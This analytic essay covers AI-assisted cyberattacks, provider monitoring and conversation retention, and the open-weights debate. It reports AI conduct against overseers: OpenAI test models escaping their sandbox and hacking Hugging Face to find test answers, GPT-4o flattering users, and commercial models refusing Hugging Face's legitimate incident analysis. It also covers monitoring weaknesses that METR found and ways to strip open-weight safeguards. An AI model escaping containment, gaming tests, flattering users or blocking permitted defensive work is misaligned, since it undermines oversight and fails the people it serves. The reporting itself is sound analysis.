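In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

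The operators had lied about who they were, and their individual requests looked like routine technical work. Their sustained activity eventually gave them away. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations a second, a rate no human could have kept up.

Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

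A provider can detect attackers more reliably if it links each person's requests. Suppose that a filter flags 1% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an honest programmer's. A single flag means little, because honest programmers vastly outnumber attackers. But over 1,000 requests, the attacker averages ten flags and the programmer one. If the provider investigates every account with six or more flags, it will catch about 93% of such attackers and wrongly investigate about six in 10,000 honest programmers. This assumes that the flags are independent and that the provider knows which requests come from the same person. The second assumption often fails, as it did when three Chinese companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude.

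If an AI provider closes an attacker's account, the attacker may just move to another service. Warning the victim can do more lasting good, because an organisation that knows about the intruders can shut them out whichever AI model they use next. The provider can often give that warning, because an attacker who uses its model to break into a network usually has to reveal which network they are targeting.

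A warning can still come too late to prevent serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. A July 2026 Microsoft report on one of the group's methods, an attack on hotel wi-fi, supports Anthropic's account of what the group did, but not the claim that Anthropic disrupted it.

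In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model on that company's account. They used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking new customers' identities would not have stopped them, because the account belonged to an honest customer.

### Repairing or withdrawing a model

A provider can also change the model that everyone uses. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they described bad plans or sounded distressed. After a weekend of complaints, OpenAI adjusted the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

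OpenAI explained on May 2 that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The company had no specific test for flattery before launch. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other results looked good and OpenAI released it.

This is strong evidence that a provider can withdraw a faulty model quickly. None of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had to install anything to get the old version back. But OpenAI's control over the model is also why they all received the faulty version within a day or so, and it was largely users who noticed what the company's tests had missed.

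### Giving defenders access first

The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before the public, were part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the project's partners.

In about six weeks, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

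Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Far fewer flaws reached each successive stage between discovery and repair.

| High- and critical-severity flaws in open-source software | By May 22, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged | 6,202 |
| Security researchers checked | 1,752 |
| Researchers judged real | 1,587 |
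| Researchers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports had not been fully checked, because the maintainers had asked to receive them that way. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. More seriously, it acknowledged that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down.

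Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, since attackers could use them to find unpatched flaws. That reason no longer applies once a patch is in wide use, so outsiders should be able to check more of Anthropic's claims over time.

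Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, made such a check nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic then counted 26,153 findings of all severities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 2,736 of them in Anthropic's public ledger, which marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Claude had also overstated the severity of many flaws. Where the ledger recorded both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

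The 247 withdrawn and duplicate findings made up about 9% of the ledger, as expected if Anthropic is right that 91.4% of the findings it had checked were real. Garrity doubts that figure because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than repairs, but that comparison is misleading. The ledger isn't enough to confirm the figure either, because maintainers had not yet fixed or rejected most of the reports.

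The head start was clearly useful to companies with paid security staff, but less so to open-source projects. By Garrity's count, maintainers had received about 2,500 findings in nearly five months, roughly 500 a month. At that rate, sending them the remaining 23,600 would take almost four years. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Many of the 23,600 may be minor or mistaken, but the backlog will almost certainly outlast the head start.

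Repairs may have sped up since then. In a speech on November 3, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received patches for more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, though he did not credit Glasswing specifically.

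Defenders also didn't always need a restricted model. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were repairing their own code. For much ordinary software, the number of people available to make repairs seems to matter more than who gets the best model first.

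### What providers miss

A provider's threat report can include only attackers the provider detected. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. It also found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. The safeguards on those models may have worked well, or people who got past them may also have got past the monitoring.

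Bengio and colleagues similarly say that the growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks comes from analyses by AI companies. These companies know the most about how people use their models, but they also want to appear vigilant.

Outsiders could estimate what share of attacks a provider misses, which would be more informative than another list of the attacks it caught. If security companies independently traced 20 attacks to Claude, and Anthropic had already caught 12 of them, that would suggest Anthropic catches about 60%, at least of the kinds of attack that security companies can see. Independent testers could also stage harmless imitation attacks without warning the monitoring team, and count how many it noticed.

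METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested a related kind of monitoring, in which AI companies watch how their own models behave when staff use them, in case a model starts to pursue aims that nobody gave it. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system and found several new ones. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses.

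That month METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing such aims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

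The criticism is of monitoring that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in an appendix on internal use, so it doesn't directly concern customers who misuse Claude. A company could be better at watching its customers than at watching its own models. The review is still a reason to distrust public accounts of monitoring, because people who saw more of the evidence were less impressed.

The reviewers had limited independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. The public doesn't always see more evidence when evaluators get more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic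 in October 2026* (2026), a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Even perfect monitoring would cover only a provider's own service. On November 24 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency explained that attack software was widely available and that attackers combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer never contacts a provider. If the attacker uses a reseller instead, the provider sees the reseller's account and may not know who is behind a request.

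This limits what providers can achieve through monitoring, though monitoring still helps because some attackers who avoid the best closed models have to settle for weaker ones. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Victims could have protected themselves against these attacks more reliably than any AI provider could have.

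### Conversations as a target

A provider can block a dangerous request without an archive, by scoring the request for risk, refusing it and deleting it. It can also withdraw a model or give defenders early access without keeping anyone's conversations. But it needs stored records to connect requests made on different days, and to find out what an attacker did before anyone noticed.

An AI provider's archive of conversations is its closest equivalent to an escrow agent's keys. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' plans. Someone who breaks into the archive may be able to read the messages without decrypting them, a weakness that Abelson and colleagues noted in social networks in 2015.

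In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, and nobody has established whether someone else had found it first. The danger came from running a service and storing what people typed into it, not from keeping model weights closed, since DeepSeek publishes its weights. Any company that hosts an open-weight model can create the same danger.

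Courts can also demand stored conversations. The *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced for users. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. The order applied to most individual users of ChatGPT, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

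OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case. In November the magistrate judge ordered the company to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names doesn't always make a chat anonymous, because people often describe their jobs, families and home towns.

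The preservation order kept conversations that users thought they had erased, much as escrow keeps encryption keys that forward secrecy requires deleting. But the judge issued the order to preserve evidence for a single lawsuit, and it did not give the police a permanent way to read everyone's chats. Even so, a court can require a provider to keep data it has promised to delete.

Monitoring also gives some employees a legitimate reason to read private conversations, because people have to check serious flags before the provider closes an account or calls the police. A dishonest reviewer could look up a former partner or a politician. Other companies' mistakes may also expose the archive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in third-party software. Anthropic doesn't store customers' conversations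 in Slack, but the breach shows that a provider's security depends partly on its suppliers.

### Keeping less

The simplest way to reduce these dangers is to delete conversations sooner. Thirty days of records would have covered the three weeks in which criminals used the stolen API key, but not the start of a campaign that the provider discovered after two months. Earlier deletion can therefore remove evidence the provider needs, and escrow involves the same trade-off between limiting exposure and preserving the ability to investigate.

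A provider can reduce the problem by keeping only suspicious conversations for a long time. If it handles 100 million conversations a day and keeps them all for two years, it will store 73 billion. If it keeps only the flagged 0.05% for two years and deletes the rest after 30 days, it will store about 3 billion recent conversations and 37 million flagged ones. The smaller archive may be unusually sensitive, though. By the earlier calculation, nearly all the flagged conversations would be harmless, including those from nurses asking about poisons and novelists plotting fictional murders.

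Providers keep conversations to train models as well as to monitor misuse. Under Anthropic's 2025 consumer policy, the company kept ordinary chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. It could keep chats that broke its rules for up to two years, so the longest period was the one for training.

Another reply is to study conversations without having people read them. Anthropic described a system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. It works in four steps:

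1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together.
3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A model describes each remaining group, and analysts read the descriptions.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search results. Clio works well for such networks because they produce many similar conversations. A lone attacker's conversations may fall into a group too small to keep. Someone also usually has to review a customer's activity before closing the account. Clio limits what analysts see but doesn't delete the original conversations, so a thief or a court could still get them from the provider's storage.

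Some business customers can get zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider processes each request without keeping a log of its content. The 2025 preservation order did not cover OpenAI customers who had this arrangement. The provider can still run a classifier on each request, but it loses much of the evidence it would need to recognise a slow attack. Attackers would also want zero retention, so OpenAI requires customers to apply for it and decides whom to approve. Large companies can usually get approval, but people using a free chatbot can't, even when they ask about something as private as a medical test.

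## Would open weights remove the target?

Publishing a model's weights removes any reason to steal them and frees customers from depending on the developer. Attackers would still have other targets, because developers keep their strongest models closed and the companies that host open-weight models also handle conversations in readable form. After publication, the developer can never recall, monitor or repair every copy.

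### The letter and its signatories

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", the July 24 open letter organised by Microsoft, urges the government not to restrict open models too early.

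The letter compares open weights with open-source software. Open-source programs now support most of the internet, although many people in the 1980s believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Microsoft and the other signatories expect AI to benefit from openness in the same way, because many outside researchers could examine a model and find its weaknesses. They offer open weights as an alternative to the single points of failure they see in closed models.

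The comparison with software is only partly right. Nobody can read a model's weights and publish a correction, as a programmer can with source code. Researchers who have the weights can run tests that a customer can't. But the teams that succeeded in the hidden-objective experiment also had the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none documented its data as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

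The signatories concede that modified versions of released weights are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a closed provider could give them access without publishing its weights. The case for publication needs a further reason, such as evidence that providers refuse defenders access when they need it.

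The letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a count of 235 by August 2. Amazon also signed. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, stayed out at first but later signed, while Anthropic did not.

The Next Web had pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would gain most from a crackdown on open models. OpenAI and Google therefore signed the letter somewhat against their own interest, which makes their support more credible, but they gave up little by signing. The letter asks the government to fund computing for start-ups and avoid premature restrictions. It doesn't ask any signatory to publish a model. OpenAI and Google can keep their best weights secret, so thieves and spies would have the same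 reasons to attack them. The letter's policy could still reduce the number of customers who have no alternative.

### Amodei's reply

In Anthropic's reply of July 27, Dario Amodei opposed a ban, partly because barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals. He wrote that his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for war or repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army.

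Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. He thought testing should be used to determine whether open models are riskier. He also agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights increase competition and give customers more control.

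Regulators who tested open and closed models in the same way would not end up treating them the same. Suppose a model can give real help to someone making a weapon, and its provider's filters block 95% of such requests. A regulator might let the provider sell access to the model. But the filters don't come with the downloaded weights, so the regulator would have to judge an open release without them and would probably refuse it. A rule that never mentioned open weights could therefore keep the most capable models closed. That may be the right outcome, but it explains why supporters of open weights may not find Amodei's opposition to a ban very reassuring.

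Testing also has to cover every country, because one developer outside the system could publish what the others had held back. Amodei accepts this and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour this programme, because limits on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese companies that undercut its prices. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

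### Brittle chokepoints and spread-out defences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object to any safety policy that depends mainly on limiting who has powerful AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call such a policy brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Limits on nuclear weapons work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.
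2. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months.
3. Restrictions would therefore have to keep growing, from chips to open weights and perhaps to the movement of researchers.
4. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat them all.
5. If governments had neglected other defences in the meantime, the damage would be greater.

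This weakness differs from the one the cryptographers found in escrow, which was that someone could break into a concentrated target. A chokepoint can also fail when someone goes around it. Even perfect security at Anthropic would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Rewards for reporting flaws, better browsers and faster patching did more than restricting the tools would have. They don't claim that this prevented all harm. Teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect schools,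 hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

They also cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s, including export controls and built-in access for the state. The government eventually dropped those restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. They use this example to argue that controls on a useful tool burden many people who have done nothing wrong. As a counterexample, they note that terrorism with dynamite led the United States to accept more surveillance.

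This position is weakest in biology, where Amodei worries that attackers may outpace defenders. A software company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to millions of people. Giving defenders more copies of the model would not speed up manufacturing or clinical trials much.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a model's advice is only one step towards a biological attack. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps, and these measures would also help against attackers who never used AI. Their reply is strong as long as the physical steps stay difficult. But screening is a kind of chokepoint too, and the measures must be in place before the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves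 say the US government has been slow to fund them.

If a comparable open model appears a few months later, withholding a model also leaves too little time to build defences that take years. For biology, it is reasonable to want both closed weights and resilience. Closed weights give enough time only if nearly every capable developer keeps its weights closed, and resilience works only if governments start early.

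Attackers may have the advantage in ordinary cybercrime as well. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That is true of many hospitals, but it is also a reason to give them better tools and more staff.

### When commercial models refused to help

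An incident that month illustrated the letter's claim about defenders. Hugging Face, the website where most people download open-weight models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to work out from more than 17,000 logged events what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which actions were decoys.

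Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work, but not all of it.

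Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days. The attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed within Hugging Face.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off. The models escaped from the isolated test system and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI later shut down the unreleased prototype involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

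The case is good evidence for the advice Hugging Face drew from it, to have a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines before an attack. Such a backup protects against refusals as well as outages. The case also supports the letter's warning that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, since the danger came from a private test at a closed provider.

The case is much weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2, which was already available, was good enough for the job despite being months behind the best closed models. The attack also did not show that criminals with open models outmatch defenders with closed ones, because no criminal took part. Hugging Face has engineers and chips that most victims lack. It signed the July letter and makes its money from open models, but it still wrote that the case was not an argument against safety measures on commercial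 models.

Providers partly address this problem with trusted-access programmes, which give approved defenders a model that refuses less. OpenAI introduced one in February 2026, with identity checks for individuals. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed. The programme existed when the attack began, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only afterwards. Membership would not have changed how Anthropic's models responded, although Hugging Face could have switched to OpenAI's.

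A company can solve the timing problem by applying for access before an incident, but the privacy problem is harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that the more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, so a victim might have to let the provider keep logs containing stolen credentials. The provider also still decides who qualifies.

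Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting honest defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, thought providers should control access more precisely rather than abandon their safeguards. Soni and Singh quote both in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The two views are compatible because better vetting would help companies that can wait for approval, and a local model would help those that can't.

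### What release ends, and what it leaves

| | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Theft of those weights | Pointless, because anyone can download them |
| Failure of the developer | Customers can keep running the model |
| Unwanted updates | Customers can keep the version they tested |
| Recall | Impossible once copies have spread |
| Monitoring | Each host sees only its own customers |
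| Repair | Everyone who runs a copy has to install the new version |
| Stored conversations | They stay with the customer, or with the company that hosts the model |
| Dependence on chip makers | Unchanged |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the losses as permanent. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models' safeguards barely interfered with the institute's hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied after a few more attempts.

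Repairs to open-weight models reach users slowly. Suppose a developer publishes a corrected model, and each month 20% of the people still running the faulty one switch. After six months, 0.8^6, or about 26%, of the original users would still have the fault. Honest users may delay because updating takes work, as phone companies did before Salt Typhoon. Anyone who benefits from the fault will never update. By contrast, OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day.

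Releasing the weights also moves some of the concentration to hosting companies. Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A break-in or an outage at a host that large could harm many people, even though its customers can move to another host.

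Download sites are another shared dependency. The July intruder reached several of Hugging Face's internal systems, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models. An intruder who replaced a popular model with an altered copy could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. Criminals can also spread malware without breaking in. A fake OpenAI page became one of the site's trending entries before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the genuine file, but this protects only the users who check it.

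Many open-weight models are also altered versions of a few originals. If someone trained a flaw or a secret loyalty into one of those originals, its descendants might inherit it, and hospitals that thought they were using different models could have the same fault.

All of these models need chips from a small number of suppliers. Amodei's case for export controls relies on this concentration, because China can't make enough advanced chips itself. A country that downloads the best open model still needs permission to buy the hardware to run it.

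### Can safeguards survive release?

The losses would matter less if a published model couldn't do the most dangerous things. Ordinary safety training doesn't achieve this, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the simplest method, removing dangerous material from the training data. The researchers used keyword lists and a machine-learning filter to find text related to biological threats, and removed about 8% to 9% of the data (University of Oxford, 2025). They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. To imitate an attacker trying to restore the knowledge, they trained the models further on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models with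 earlier kinds of protection, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is strong evidence that filtering makes misuse harder. It does not make a model harmless, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request or a search tool supplied it. A state could also do much more retraining than the researchers tried.

Filtering has a practical drawback too. Vaccine researchers may need the very knowledge that the developer removed, and training a second leading model for them would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way round this, called GRAM. It works in three steps:

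1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra weights, or module, for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on virology, for example, most of the learning goes into the virology module, and the developer sometimes freezes the general weights entirely.
3. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and leave the rest of the model intact.

The researchers built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist computer code into a model with 800 million weights. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training the model on that subject, and retraining on malicious data did not easily restore the knowledge. The same retraining restored almost everything that an older method had tried to remove from a finished model, which suggests that the older method had only hidden the knowledge.

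Amodei mentioned this research, which AE Studio carried out with Anthropic, as a promising way to make open weights safer. It is at an early stage. The largest model tested had five billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The researchers measured how well a model predicted text about each subject, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. Removing a subject set larger models back further relative to a full model of the same size, but they still predicted text about it better than smaller ones did. Anthropic had not used the method in its production models.

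A developer that adopted GRAM could publish the model without its virology module and keep the full version for approved laboratories. Thieves would have a reason to steal the full version, so the developer would still need to guard a closed model. Guarding it should be easier because it would have fewer customers.

Other results show the risk of trusting any single test. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two known attacks that involve no retraining got past published protections, which had been designed mainly to resist retraining. *TamperBench* (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and reports that researchers' results are hard to compare because their attacks and measures differ so much. For now, no developer can promise that a safeguard will last once the weights are public.

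Hacking ability may also be harder to remove from a model than knowledge of virology. Finding security flaws takes largely the same skills as programming well, and few customers would want a model without those skills.

### How far behind are open models?

Closed weights delay misuse only until someone publishes an equally capable model, and recent estimates of that delay range from about three to seven months.

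*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, the research group Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January.

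The gap is wider in cybersecurity. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on longer simulated break-ins it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

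| Ability tested | Source | Date in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | May | 4 months on average |
| General | Raschka | December | About 3 months, or 6 for the best American model |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | October | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show that the gap in cybersecurity grew between July and October, because the two estimates used different tests. Even under a single method, the estimated lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days when Moonshot published it on November 4 to 93 days a month later, although the model had not changed. All the estimates leave out unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the strongest AI in existence than the estimates suggest. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview brought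 in April.

How much a gap of three to seven months matters depends on the task. A hospital that wants its letters summarised gives up very little by using the best open model. A browser maker can repair hundreds of flaws in that time, as Mozilla did with early access to Mythos Preview. A government could do little more than begin preparing for an engineered virus.

The gap may also depend on the closed models themselves. Amodei argues that Chinese developers are within a few months of American ones because of distillation, and US agencies allege that Kimi K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5. If they are right and providers learn to prevent distillation, open models will fall further behind and become weaker substitutes when a closed service fails.
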